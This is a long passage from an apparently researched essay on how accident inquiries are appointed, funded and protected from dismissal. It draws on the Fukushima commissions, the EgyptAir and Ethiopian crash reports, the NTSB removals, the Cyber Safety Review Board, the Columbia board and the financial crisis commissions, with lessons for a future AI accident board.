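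This is probably the clearest contribution that independence made at Fukushima, although it is difficult to separate from that of the legal powers. Comparison with the private commission helps a little. That commission had no legal powers and poor access, but it also gave a detailed account of how the regulators had become so weak, tracing Japan's nuclear policy back to the 1950s. So it was possible to reach a critical judgment of the regulators without compelling anyone, but proving that officials had asked the industry to write their excuses for them took a legal demand.

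However, independence did not always produce the harshest view. The bodies disagreed about whether TEPCO had wanted to withdraw all its workers from the plant on 15 March and Kan had stopped it. The Diet's commission largely accepted the company's denial and blamed the episode on poor communication by TEPCO's president. The private commission was more doubtful of the company, and the government's committee could not settle the matter. The Diet's commission was also more forgiving about the government's radiation forecasts. It thought the forecasts lacked the data needed to guide the evacuation, whereas the government's own committee thought officials could have used them.

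### The earthquake theory and the two critics on the Diet's commission

Of the four bodies, only the Diet's commission gave serious weight to the possibility that the earthquake had damaged a reactor's vital equipment before the tsunami arrived. Nuclear Engineering International explained that this mattered because strong earthquakes are relatively common in Japan. If shaking alone could cripple a reactor, higher sea walls would not be enough to make other reactors safe.

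Two of the ten commissioners were known critics. Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist, had warned for years that an earthquake could set off a nuclear disaster, and in 2006 he resigned from a government panel that was revising the earthquake rules for reactors. Mitsuhiko Tanaka, a science writer, had helped design the pressure vessel of Fukushima's Unit 4 as an engineer at Babcock Hitachi in the 1970s. Within weeks of the accident, he was arguing publicly that the earthquake might have broken pipes at Unit 1 and caused cooling water to leak.

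In *Report on the National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation*, Tanaka writes that when he joined the commission, people already regarded him as convinced that the earthquake had triggered the disaster, a view he had expressed in many books, magazines and lectures. He worried that the evidence might force him to judge his own belief publicly, which "would not be a pleasant thing to do".

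The commission made this worse by dividing its members into working groups that had little contact with one another. Tanaka and Ishibashi co-chaired the group investigating the accident itself and were its only members. Tanaka had more experience of reactor design than anyone else on the commission, but he had left the field 35 years earlier. Both had a public record on one technical question, and the commission seems to have had nobody of equal expertise whose job was to argue the other side.

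Their case rested on several observations:

- The plant had shaken hard for more than 50 seconds, and TEPCO had not finished the reinforcements that newer earthquake guidelines required.
- A crack small enough to escape the instruments could still have drained tens of tons of cooling water in ten hours, which would be enough to damage the core.
- Contractors had seen water leaking on the fourth floor of Unit 1's reactor building just after the earthquake.
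- None of Unit 1's operators had heard its pressure relief valve open, although workers heard the valves at Units 2 and 3. A leak that lowered the pressure would explain the silence.
- One of Unit 1's two emergency power systems appeared to have failed before the tsunami could have reached it.

TEPCO had said that the tsunami's second, larger wave arrived at 15:35. Yoshinori Ito, a lawyer assisting the commission, noticed that this was when the wave passed a gauge 1.5 kilometres out to sea. He estimated that it reached the coast at about 15:37. A reactor operator had testified that the backup generator stopped at 15:36 or earlier, which on Ito's estimate was before the wave arrived. TEPCO accepted in writing that its time referred to the gauge, but according to Tanaka, its final report still gave 15:35 as the arrival time. People who doubted the official explanation had found a real weakness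 in it, which the three other inquiries had not raised.

The commission's wording was less careful than this work. It formally concluded that there was "a possibility" of earthquake damage and of a small leak at Unit 1, and it asked a third party to examine both points. But a few paragraphs later, the executive summary concludes that both the earthquake and the tsunami damaged Unit 1. It supports this with the same kind of circumstantial evidence, including the mere possibility of a leak and the operators' worry that there might be one.

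Japan's new nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, took up the commission's request, and its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) answered most of the commission's points in turn. On the leak, the regulator compared the recorded pressure inside the containment vessel, the steel structure around the reactor, with computer calculations. The calculations matched the record well when the regulator assumed that no water had escaped. Even a leak of 0.23 cubic metres an hour, roughly the flow through a hole of two square millimetres, would have pushed the pressure well above the recorded level by the time the tsunami came. At that rate, 2.3 tons would have escaped in ten hours, far less than the tens of tons the commission had suggested.

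New data from a recorder at the plant showed the regulator that a switchboard lost its voltage within the minute before 15:36:59, while its generator was still producing electricity. The generator had therefore not broken down, and a circuit breaker had probably cut it off. Inspectors found no burns or other physical damage on the switchboard, but water had reached the low-lying contacts that would open the breaker. Water would have reached the other switchboard later, which would explain why it failed second. The regulator concluded that flooding caused the power failure. It attributed the fourth-floor leak to water slopping out of the fuel storage pool above and thought the relief valve had probably worked.

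The regulator had an interest in the outcome, because a finding that earthquakes could cripple reactors would have complicated its decisions about which ones could restart. It also used data and reports from TEPCO. But it set out its measurements and assumptions, so other specialists can dispute them one at a time. It left open whether certain valves in Unit 1's emergency cooling system were open or closed after the power failed.

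The regulator could not check one part of the commission's work. The Diet's commission had relied on operators who said they shut down the emergency cooling system to look for leaks, which contradicted TEPCO's explanation. The regulator asked for the interview records, but the National Diet Library, which held them, refused to release them because its disclosure rules did not cover documents from parliamentary investigations. The separation from the government that had given the commission its evidence also prevented later investigators from seeing it.

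The argument continued in Niigata, the prefecture that hosts the plant TEPCO wanted to restart. An expert committee there studied the question for years and inspected Fukushima twice. The Niigata Prefecture Technical Committee's *福島第一原子力発電所事故の検証* (2020), its review of the accident, reports no objective evidence that the earthquake had damaged Unit 1's emergency cooling system, but also no decisive ground for excluding damage. The committee reached much the same view on the power failure, where the dispute had narrowed to a minute or two in the wave's arrival time at Unit 1's turbine building. TEPCO put the arrival after 15:36, one committee member after 15:37, and Ito after 15:38. Niigata Prefecture's *福島第一原発事故に関する３つの検証* (2023), a summary of the prefecture's reviews, repeats that nothing settles whether the tsunami or the earthquake caused the power failure.

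Niigata's conclusion supports the earthquake theory less strongly than it may seem to, because the committee had decided at the outset to keep any possibility it could not exclude, even an improbable one. Its purpose was to make another plant safer, and the rule is sensible for choosing precautions but a poor guide to what probably happened. The committee also did not bring a fresh view to the question. Tanaka explains in *Current Situation of the Verification of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* that he was a core member of the small group that examined the earthquake question, and that he also held closed meetings with TEPCO to see its confidential documents.

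On present evidence, the tsunami explains the loss of emergency power at Unit 1 better than the earthquake does, and a significant leak before the tsunami looks unlikely. A smaller crack remains possible, and some of the equipment that could settle the question has been too radioactive to inspect. It is harder to say whether Tanaka's and Ishibashi's prior convictions shaped the commission's finding. They had grounds for doubt, because TEPCO's timing was wrong and the commission cited an analysis by a government safety organisation that also could not exclude a small leak. Their convictions probably influenced which question the commission pursued and how confidently it answered that question in its summary. A third member with reactor expertise and no public position might have kept the question and corrected the summary's wording.

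### Two air crashes on which governments disagreed

Fukushima's investigators all came from one country, but air crash investigations often involve several. Under international rules, the state leading the investigation must let certain other states take part, including the one where the aircraft was designed. These states may have opposing interests in the result.

EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, crashed into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. Because the aircraft came down in international waters, Egypt had the right to lead the investigation, but it delegated it to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The flight recorders showed that the aircraft began to dive soon after the captain had left the cockpit, when the relief first officer was alone at the controls. In its 2002 report, the US board attributed the crash to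 that officer's control inputs but said it had not determined why he made them.

Egypt's civil aviation authority denied that the officer had dived the aircraft deliberately. It argued that a mechanical fault in the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, was a plausible cause that the Americans had not investigated well enough. Each government reached the explanation that suited it. The US account cleared an American manufacturer and the American officials who had certified its aircraft, while the Egyptian account cleared a pilot employed by Egypt's state-owned airline.

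Both sides had broadly the same recordings and wreckage, so differences in access do little to explain the disagreement. The US board tested a series of possible elevator failures and found that none would have produced the recorded flight path and that the pilots could have recovered from any of them. The Egyptian authority pointed to damaged parts in the tail but did not establish a failure that fitted the whole flight. In March 1999, seven months before the crash, the US board had concluded that a jammed rudder valve probably caused the 1994 crash of a Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh, so it did not always protect Boeing. National interest may explain why Egypt disputed the finding so strongly, but the engineering tests are a better reason for choosing between the two reports.

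The second case is Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed a few minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. A crash in Indonesia less than five months earlier had involved the same system.

This time Ethiopia led the investigation, and its final report, published in December 2022, named MCAS and the false sensor reading as the most probable cause. The US board agreed about the role of MCAS but disagreed about why the sensor had failed. The Ethiopian investigators linked the failure to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, whereas the Americans thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. The Americans also objected that the report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines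 at high power while the aircraft gained speed and became harder to control.

Again the differences followed each side's interests. A production fault counted against Boeing, and the crew worked for an airline owned by the Ethiopian state. France's air accident agency, the BEA, which had read the flight recorders for the Ethiopian investigators, also said in its published comments that their report neglected the crew's performance. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, so commercial interest would hardly have led the BEA to spread the blame beyond Boeing. A body's conclusion deserves more weight when it does not favour its own side, so the BEA's comments support the American complaint about the crew, though they do not settle the dispute about the bird.

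The agreement on MCAS is also limited evidence about the effect of investigators' ties, which may show mainly in matters that other evidence has not yet settled. By the time Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, regulators around the world had grounded the 737 MAX and Boeing had redesigned the software. In January 2021 the company had also admitted, in a settlement of a criminal charge, that two of its pilots had deceived US officials about the system. An American agency that denied the role of MCAS in 2022 would not have been credible.

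### The limits of comparing reports

In each of these cases, the bodies differed in other ways besides their ties, including their aims. TEPCO's interim *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* of December 2011 describes an inquiry into the sequence of events and into technical measures for other plants. The Diet told its commission to examine the history of nuclear policy and how officials had approved it. That difference alone would lead the commission to write more about the regulators than TEPCO did. This only partly excuses TEPCO, however, because the company chose its own subject.

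The investigations also differed in time and access. The Diet's commission had about six months, which its chairman described as "a virtual mission impossible". The regulator published its analysis more than two years later, with recorder data that the earlier investigators had lacked, so its different answer on the power failure was at least partly due to better evidence. The private commission could not question TEPCO's leaders and took much of its technical account from the government committee's interim report, so its view that earthquake damage was unlikely was not a fully independent confirmation of the government's view. Counting how many reports agree can be misleading when some of them relied on others.

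It is also hard to tell whether a harsher report is more accurate or its writers were just more willing to condemn, because there is no agreed list of true causes to check the reports against. Lukner and Sakaki conclude that the four reports mostly agree on the basic problems, though TEPCO's differs on some points, and that together they give a fuller picture than any one of them.

A statistical study relating investigators' ties to the causes they name across many accidents would help, but none appears to exist. Aviation would be the natural field for one. The state that leads an investigation must invite comments on its draft from the other states taking part, and must either amend the report or, if those states wish, attach their comments. A researcher could record how often each state blames its own pilots, airlines and manufacturers, and how often it blames those of other countries.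 This would miss disagreements that the states resolved in private, and it would show which way investigators lean but not who was right.

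## Deciding who appoints, funds and can dismiss the investigators

Before an investigation can begin, someone has to choose the investigators, fund them and decide who can dismiss them. Accident boards are the best place to study these choices because governments have had decades to write rules for them, and politicians have recently tested several of those rules.

### The US National Transportation Safety Board

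Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within the new Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated it from the department in 1974, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Until then, the NTSB had to judge the work of its own department, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so many crashes raise questions about its decisions. The NTSB identifies a probable cause and makes recommendations but cannot regulate anyone, so it has no safety rules of its own to defend after an accident.

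The rules on membership are in the U.S. Code's *§ 1111. General organization*:

- The president appoints five members, and the Senate must approve each one.
- No more than three can come from the same political party.
- The president must choose at least three for their technical qualifications, professional standing and knowledge of a field such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering or human factors.
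- Members serve for five years. Someone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the previous member's term.
- The president may remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".
- The board needs three members present to act.

Members serve five-year terms and presidents serve four, so a new president normally inherits members that someone else chose. The limit on party membership is weaker than it looks, because it caps how many seats one party can hold without guaranteeing the other any, so a president can comply by leaving seats empty. Members may also stay on after their terms end until a successor arrives. This prevents gaps, but they then keep their jobs only until the president chooses to replace them.

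Career specialists, rather than the members, carry out the investigations, working in separate offices for aviation, highways, railways, pipelines and shipping. A specialist leads each case, with help from engineers from the manufacturer and airline. The staff draft the report, and the members question them about it at a public meeting before voting on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. Members can discuss a case in private but cannot vote there, and they must later publish a summary and a list of who attended. A political appointee who wanted to protect an airline would therefore have to overrule the specialists in public.

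The chair is a weak point in the separation, because the chair appoints and supervises the staff, sets their pay, distributes the work and oversees spending. The other members control only their own small offices. The board as a whole sets general policy, but a chair who wanted to slow down an awkward investigation could do so in many ways before any vote.

Congress pays for the NTSB through a yearly appropriation, so no airline can withhold money from it. The president proposes the amount, which for 2027 was $187 million, including $42 million to move the headquarters. The agency warned that without the moving money it would have to cut safety staff significantly. It had already shrunk from 445 employees in the 2024 fiscal year to 416 in September 2025, after retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze. This does not look like punishment for a finding, since the agency's yearly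 funding had risen from $129.3 million to $145 million over two years and it obtained some exemptions from the freeze. But a government that wanted to punish an investigating body for a finding could limit its money and hiring without mentioning the case.

### Two dismissals and *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 5 May 2025 Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman, received an email from the White House personnel office dismissing him immediately without giving grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. He sued a month later, arguing that the removal was illegal and that Congress had meant to insulate the board from presidential pressure (Democracy Forward, *Alvin Brown v Trump Complaint*, 2025). That December he added a claim of racial discrimination. The government's main defence was that the removal clause was unconstitutional (Fortune, 2025).

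The Supreme Court took up that argument in the case of Rebecca Slaughter, whom President Trump had dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the ruling of 29 June 2026. The justices held, six to three, that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove commissioners who exercise that power at will. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had been the basis for the independence of many federal commissions. The dissenters objected that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the majority had left the limits of its rule unclear. On the same day, the Court kept the protection against at-will removal for Federal Reserve governors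 because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition".

It was unclear whether the ruling covered accident investigators. The FTC writes binding regulations, judges cases and sues companies. The NTSB has much less power, although it hears pilots' and mariners' appeals against penalties and can go to court to enforce a demand for evidence. On 31 October 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich held that NTSB members do wield executive power and that the president may remove them. Krumins and Hamilton (2026) report in *Brown v. Deleeuw* that she dismissed Brown's suit and a second one he had brought. The removal clause is still in the statute, but unless a higher court disagrees, it no longer protects members from dismissal.

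Anyone designing a similar American body for AI now has to weigh protecting its members from dismissal against giving it strong investigative powers. A board that only asked questions and published the answers might persuade a court that it does not exercise executive power. But the power to compel evidence is among those most likely to count against it, and giving that up to protect the members' jobs would not be worth it, because the developer holds the logs that investigators need.

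The second member dismissed was Todd Inman, a public face of the investigation into the collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House dismissed him in March 2026 without giving him a reason. Three days later, according to Transport Topics' *White House Says It Fired NTSB Member Over Misconduct*, the White House cited reports that he had drunk on the job and harassed staff, which Inman flatly denied. His term had been due to run until the end of 2027. If the allegations were true, they might well have justified removal under the old clause. That clause also allowed a dismissed member to make the government defend its reasons in court. Without that, the public has little way to tell whether a dismissal was deserved or political.

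Michael Graham, who followed Brown as vice chairman, retired on 2 October 2026, as the NTSB (2026) had announced in August. The board's website now lists three members: Jennifer Homendy (the chair), Thomas Chapman and John DeLeeuw. The board needs three members to act, so one more dismissal or resignation would stop it from adopting reports. DeLeeuw was managing director of safety and efficiency at American Airlines when the Senate confirmed him in February 2026, according to VAI (2026), a helicopter industry association. If he had to recuse himself from a crash involving his old employer, and the board could not count him as present, the other two members could not decide the case.

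There is no sign yet that the dismissals have changed a finding. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reports that the board rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to its recommendations after the Washington collision. Homendy said that one system the FAA had declined to mandate could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before impact. So members who had watched the president dismiss two colleagues were still willing to criticise one of his agencies. This is a fairly easy test of their independence compared with a finding that would embarrass the White House itself, because the board had already made the recommendations and has quarrelled with the FAA under many presidents.

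Congress still has some ways to protect a board. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate approval of members, minimum attendance and a requirement for more than a bare majority, which could force the president's party to win over at least one member from the other side. But a president can also use an attendance rule to stop the board from acting, by dismissing members and nominating no replacements. Congress could also put the investigators under its own authority, as Japan's Diet did with its Fukushima commission. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice Roberts as accepting that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Those investigators would depend on the goodwill of Congress, which may be an improvement when the failure involves a government department, but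 less of one when it involves a law that Congress passed.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether career staff keep their protection from dismissal. In October 2026, federal judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that civil service law usurps the president's power, according to Wagner (2026) in *Judge*. If higher courts agree with him, the specialists who draft an NTSB report will be harder to dismiss than the board members who vote on it.

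### Investigators under the ministry they examine

Most countries have no equivalent of the NTSB's party limits and Senate votes. Annex 13, the international standard, requires each state to have an investigation authority independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere. It does not prescribe who appoints the members, how long they serve or what protects their budget. A state can also notify the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the rules, that its practice differs.

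European Union Regulation 996/2010 bars investigators from taking instructions from anybody and requires their authority to be "functionally independent" of the bodies that certify aircraft, license pilots or run airports and air traffic control. Governments must give the authority an adequate budget and give investigators a status that guarantees their independence. An authority can meet these conditions while being one of a transport ministry's agencies, as Germany's is. This arrangement works as long as the ministry leaves the investigators alone, and it is under most strain when the ministry's own decisions may have contributed to the deaths under investigation.

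On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed on its belly at Muan airport in South Korea, ran off the end of the runway and hit a mound that contained concrete and supported navigation antennas. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. The transport ministry was responsible for airport safety and initially said the structure had complied with the rules. South Korea's accident board belonged to the same ministry. The board's chair was a former ministry official, and one of its permanent members ran the ministry's aviation policy office.

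Within weeks the chair had offered to resign and the policy official had stood aside. These steps removed two conflicts of interest but left the board inside the ministry. In July 2025 investigators told bereaved families that the pilots appeared to have shut down the less damaged of the two engines after a bird strike. The families objected that the board was blaming dead pilots when it had yet to account for the concrete in the mound, and the board cancelled its press briefing. The engine finding may be correct, but the families had good reason to ask whether investigators employed by the ministry would examine the mound as closely as they had examined the pilots' actions.

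About a year after the Jeju Air crash, South Korea's legislature voted to move the accident investigation board from the transport ministry to the prime minister's office. This separates the board from the officials who oversee airports, although the prime minister supervises them too. The reform came late for this investigation, since the old board had already gathered much of the evidence and lost the families' trust.

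### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest American precedent for an AI accident board is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which dealt with computer security. President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create it in May 2021, and it began work in February 2022 with 15 members. Robert Silvers, a senior official in the department, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was his deputy. Other members came from government agencies such as the FBI and from companies including Verizon, Palo Alto Networks and, at first, Microsoft. Members served part-time, and the board could not compel evidence.

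The department's control over the agenda mattered from the start. Biden had ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into federal agencies through a software update. Instead, the board first reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. Officials said the government had already studied SolarWinds closely. The Log4j flaw was serious, but it was less embarrassing than SolarWinds for the agencies represented on the board and for Microsoft, whose products the hackers had exploited in some of the break-ins.

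The board's third report, in April 2024, showed that a body like this could be tough on a powerful company. Hackers linked to China had stolen a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also corrected the company's post-mortem. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. By November it had admitted to the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the board asked about it repeatedly.

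Adkins did not take part in that review, because Google competes with Microsoft. Dmitri Alperovitch, who had co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and left it in 2020, acted as deputy chair. Recusal dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest but also excluded expertise, since many of the people who understand large cloud systems best work for Microsoft's rivals. It also left doubt about the impartiality of former executives from the same market. That doubt matters little here, because Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the report identified.

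On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting secretary of homeland security ended the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees, including this board. He wrote in his memo of avoiding the misuse of resources. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and that work stopped without a report. The department named no replacements during 2025, although several senators asked it to.

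Nothing in the memo suggests that the secretary objected to the Salt Typhoon investigation in particular. The board was an advisory committee created by executive order and housed in a department, and no statute protected its members or required anyone to replace them. An AI board with the same legal status could lose all its members during an investigation, even if it had already written an excellent report about another company.

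### Repairing the Columbia board midway

An appointing body can also fix a weak arrangement after an investigation has begun. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven crew. The same day, NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated a board under a plan the agency had written after the loss of Challenger in 1986. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, chaired it. Most of the first members held safety or accident posts in the armed forces and transport agencies, and one ran a NASA research centre. The plan had already specified most of these posts, which at least made it hard for NASA to choose people to suit the accident.

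The charter was the larger problem because it had the board report to O'Keefe, assigned it NASA staff and set a deadline of about 60 days. Members of Congress from both parties objected that an agency under investigation should not have this much influence, and some wanted a presidential commission instead. Gehman also pressed for changes, and within weeks O'Keefe had agreed to new versions of the charter that let the board hire its own staff, set its own timetable and publish its report without NASA's approval. Gehman also asked NASA to stop having managers who had worked on the flight support the investigation, and NASA reassigned them after some resistance.

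The board grew to 13 members with the addition of the retired industrial executive Roger Tetrault, the former Air Force secretary Sheila Widnall, the physicist Douglas Osheroff, the space policy scholar John Logsdon and the former astronaut Sally Ride, who had helped investigate the Challenger accident. The board was still not fully independent, because NASA put the new civilian members on its payroll. This let the board count as a group of federal employees and avoid a law requiring advisory committees to meet in public.

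In August 2003 the board reported that a piece of insulating foam had broken the shuttle's wing and that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It is unclear how much credit the new charter deserves, because eight of the 13 members had already served under the old one and nobody knows what they would have written under it. The changes to staff and publication probably mattered more than the payroll, since they removed NASA's opportunities to shape the report before anyone else saw it.

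### Signs that an outsider can check

An outsider rarely sees pressure on investigators directly, but each of these arrangements leaves traces in public documents.

| Choice | How it can go wrong | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The appointer picks loyal people or leaves seats empty | Whether the appointer's own decisions are part of the case; how long each vacancy has lasted |
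| Who can dismiss | Members fear for their jobs, or an investigation loses its members | Whether dismissals require written reasons that a court can test |
| Who pays | The payer starves the body without touching a particular case | Staff numbers and the average length of investigations over several years |
| Who provides the staff | Employees of the host organisation draft the findings | Who employs the lead investigator and the lawyers, and where they will work afterwards |
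| Who chooses the cases | The host steers the body towards safer subjects | Major failures that qualified for an investigation and did not get one |
| Who releases the report | The appointer delays it or asks for changes | Whether the public receives it on the same day as the appointer |

The simplest sign of a weak board is that it fails to publish a report. Under Annex 13, states should normally publish a final report within a year. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) cites an estimate by Mark Searle, head of safety at the airlines' trade association IATA, that states publish final reports for only about half of the accidents they investigate under the international rules. China has not published a final report on the China Eastern crash of 2022. It is unclear when India will publish its report on the Air India crash of June 2025,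 which killed 260 people.

A missing report does not prove interference. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation said the usual cause is a shortage of expert staff, though some cases are sensitive because investigators suspect that somebody crashed the aircraft deliberately. Staff shortages, however, result from government funding choices. Complex crashes also take more than a year to explain, so under Annex 13, states should publish an interim statement on each anniversary until the final report is ready. China issued brief statements on the first two anniversaries of the China Eastern crash but none on the third, and a lack of engineers is a less plausible explanation for that than for a missing final report.

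## Choosing the members of a temporary inquiry: the financial crisis commissions

A temporary inquiry starts with nobody, unlike a standing board, which already employs professional investigators when an accident happens, so whoever chooses the inquiry's members has more influence over what it finds. After the banking failures of 2008 and 2023, governments chose investigators in three ways. American party leaders each picked a share of the members. Iceland chose people for the offices they held or for their expertise. British and American regulators investigated themselves, with varying amounts of outside help.

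### Seats shared between the parties

In May 2009 Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to establish what had caused the crisis. Congress had at least six proposals to draw on, which differed mainly in who would serve, who would appoint the members and when the commission would report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for a Congressional Commission on the Financial Crisis*. Section 5 of the *Fraud Enforcement and Recovery Act of 2009* contains the rules Congress adopted. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, both Democrats, chose three members each, and the Republican leaders of the two chambers chose two each.

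The law barred serving members of Congress and anyone working for federal, state or local government from membership, but it allowed former officials, lobbyists and people with money in the financial industry. Congress added only a non-binding preference for prominent citizens with experience in fields such as banking, economics and housing.

The chair and vice chair had to come from different parties and agree on whom to hire. A subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, needed the consent of both, or a majority that included at least one Republican appointee. The law firm Davis Polk (2009) noted in *The New “Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission”* that this was a late change from earlier versions of the bill, which had required only a simple majority. Congress wrote no such rule for the findings. Six members made a quorum, so the Democratic appointees could decide the findings without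 Republican support.

| Commissioner | Background | Chosen by | Position in January 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phil Angelides (chair) | Former California treasurer | Democrats | Majority report |
| Brooksley Born | Former head of the US derivatives regulator | Democrats | Majority report |
| Byron Georgiou | Lawyer and businessman | Democrats | Majority report |
| Bob Graham | Former senator | Democrats | Majority report |
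| Heather Murren | Former Merrill Lynch analyst | Democrats | Majority report |
| John W. Thompson | Chairman of the software company Symantec | Democrats | Majority report |
| Bill Thomas (vice chair) | Former congressman | Republicans | Joint dissent |
| Keith Hennessey | Former economic adviser to President George W. Bush | Republicans | Joint dissent |
| Douglas Holtz-Eakin | Former head of the Congressional Budget Office | Republicans | Joint dissent |
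| Peter Wallison | Fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank | Republicans | Separate dissent |

The two sides worked together fairly well while gathering evidence. In June 2010 they subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, which had sent a vast number of files instead of answering the staff's questions. The commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses. Cooperation broke down over the conclusions, and in December 2010 the four Republican appointees published their own short account of the crisis, six weeks before the full report came out.

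The six Democratic appointees concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. In their account, regulators had failed to use their existing powers and had supported giving up others, while banks had borrowed too much and lenders had made mortgages that borrowers could not repay. Unregulated trading in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset, had then spread the losses. The appointees thought that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies, had contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause.

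Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas named ten causes, starting with a worldwide credit bubble. They objected that several European countries had also had housing bubbles and failing banks, under different rules and regulators, so weak American regulation could not be the main explanation. Wallison, alone, blamed American housing policy. He argued that the government had pushed Fannie, Freddie and private lenders into making risky loans, and that there would have been no crisis without them. He counted 27 million of these loans, half of all US mortgages.

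The six commissioners in the majority were all chosen by Democrats, and the four dissenters were all chosen by Republicans. If the dissenters had been picked at random from the ten commissioners, the chance of this split would have been 1 in 210. This doesn't prove that anybody ignored the evidence, because the party leaders knew the views of the people they chose. Born had tried to regulate derivatives in the 1990s, and Wallison had spent years criticising Fannie and Freddie. People with such different views could read the same documents honestly and disagree.

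Politics probably added to the disagreement. In July 2010 Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial regulation law based on roughly the same diagnosis as the commission majority's. After the Republicans won the House that November, Wallison wrote in an email, which House Democrats later released, that the separate statements should not make it harder for the new House to change or repeal the act. The Democratic appointees had the opposite incentive, because a report blaming anything other than weak regulation would have embarrassed the party that had just passed the law.

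Evidence did matter on the one claim the commission could test directly. The commission compared borrowers with fairly weak credit scores, below 660. By the end of 2008, 6.2% of those whose loans Fannie and Freddie had bought or guaranteed were seriously behind on payments, compared with 28.3% of those whose loans private firms had packaged into securities. This difference is hard to reconcile with Wallison's account, in which the two companies' loans are central. The other three Republican appointees had the same material and did not accept his explanation either.

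The disagreement between those three and the majority was harder to settle. Both sides accepted much of the story, including the bubble, the bad mortgages and the heavy borrowing. They differed on whether stricter American rules would have prevented the crisis, and no document could answer that. The European comparison is a good argument against a purely American explanation, but it is weaker than it looks because European banks had bought a lot of American mortgage securities and several of them had lax supervisors of their own. The evidence seems to have narrowed the dispute, and the appointments seem to have determined who signed what on the question that remained.

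### Seats for offices and expertise

Iceland's three big banks collapsed within a week in October 2008. The prime minister, Geir Haarde, immediately proposed an investigation, and that December parliament created a Special Investigation Commission with three members. Páll Hreinsson, a Supreme Court judge, chaired it. Tryggvi Gunnarsson was the parliamentary ombudsman, who handles complaints against officials. The third member, Sigríður Benediktsdóttir, was an economist teaching at Yale. Two of the three already held posts that required political neutrality, and no party had the right to choose a member.

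Parliament also gave the commission access to customers' accounts, which most inquiries into banks lack. Its members could override bank secrecy and demand any record. Witnesses had to answer but knew that prosecutors could not use their testimony against them. With access to the loan records, the commission could trace who had borrowed what, and from whom.

This produced findings that an inquiry relying on interviews would probably have missed. In April 2010 the commission reported, in more than 2,000 pages, that the banks had grown about twentyfold in seven years and that their largest owners had been among their largest borrowers. It also found that the banks had lent customers money to buy the banks' own shares. Such capital cannot absorb losses, because the shares and the loans lose value together, and by mid-2008 it made up more than a quarter of the banks' capital. The commission named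 seven people it considered negligent: Haarde, two other ministers, the three governors of the central bank and Jónas Fr. Jónsson, the former head of the financial regulator.

Jónsson had already tried to have Benediktsdóttir removed. In spring 2009, a few months into the inquiry, she told Yale's student newspaper that the collapse seemed to her a result of "extreme greed" and of "reckless complacency" among the institutions responsible for regulation and financial stability. He argued that she had made up her mind about people she was supposed to judge. The challenge failed, and she signed the report that found him negligent.

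His complaint had some merit. Saying that regulators had been complacent was more than a general view on banking, because the commission had to decide whether they had been negligent, and Jónsson had not yet finished giving his side. But she spoke after the inquiry had begun, so she may have been drawing on evidence she had seen rather than a view she already held. She was also one of three members, and readers can check the finding against the detailed records the commission cited. The sensible criticism is that she should have waited until the report was published before commenting.

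Removing her would also have left the commission without an economist, since the other two members were lawyers. Reserving seats for office-holders fills them with people whose neutrality is hard to attack, but few such offices require technical knowledge. The expert's seat was the only one that had to be filled at someone's discretion, and her place on the commission was the one that came under attack.

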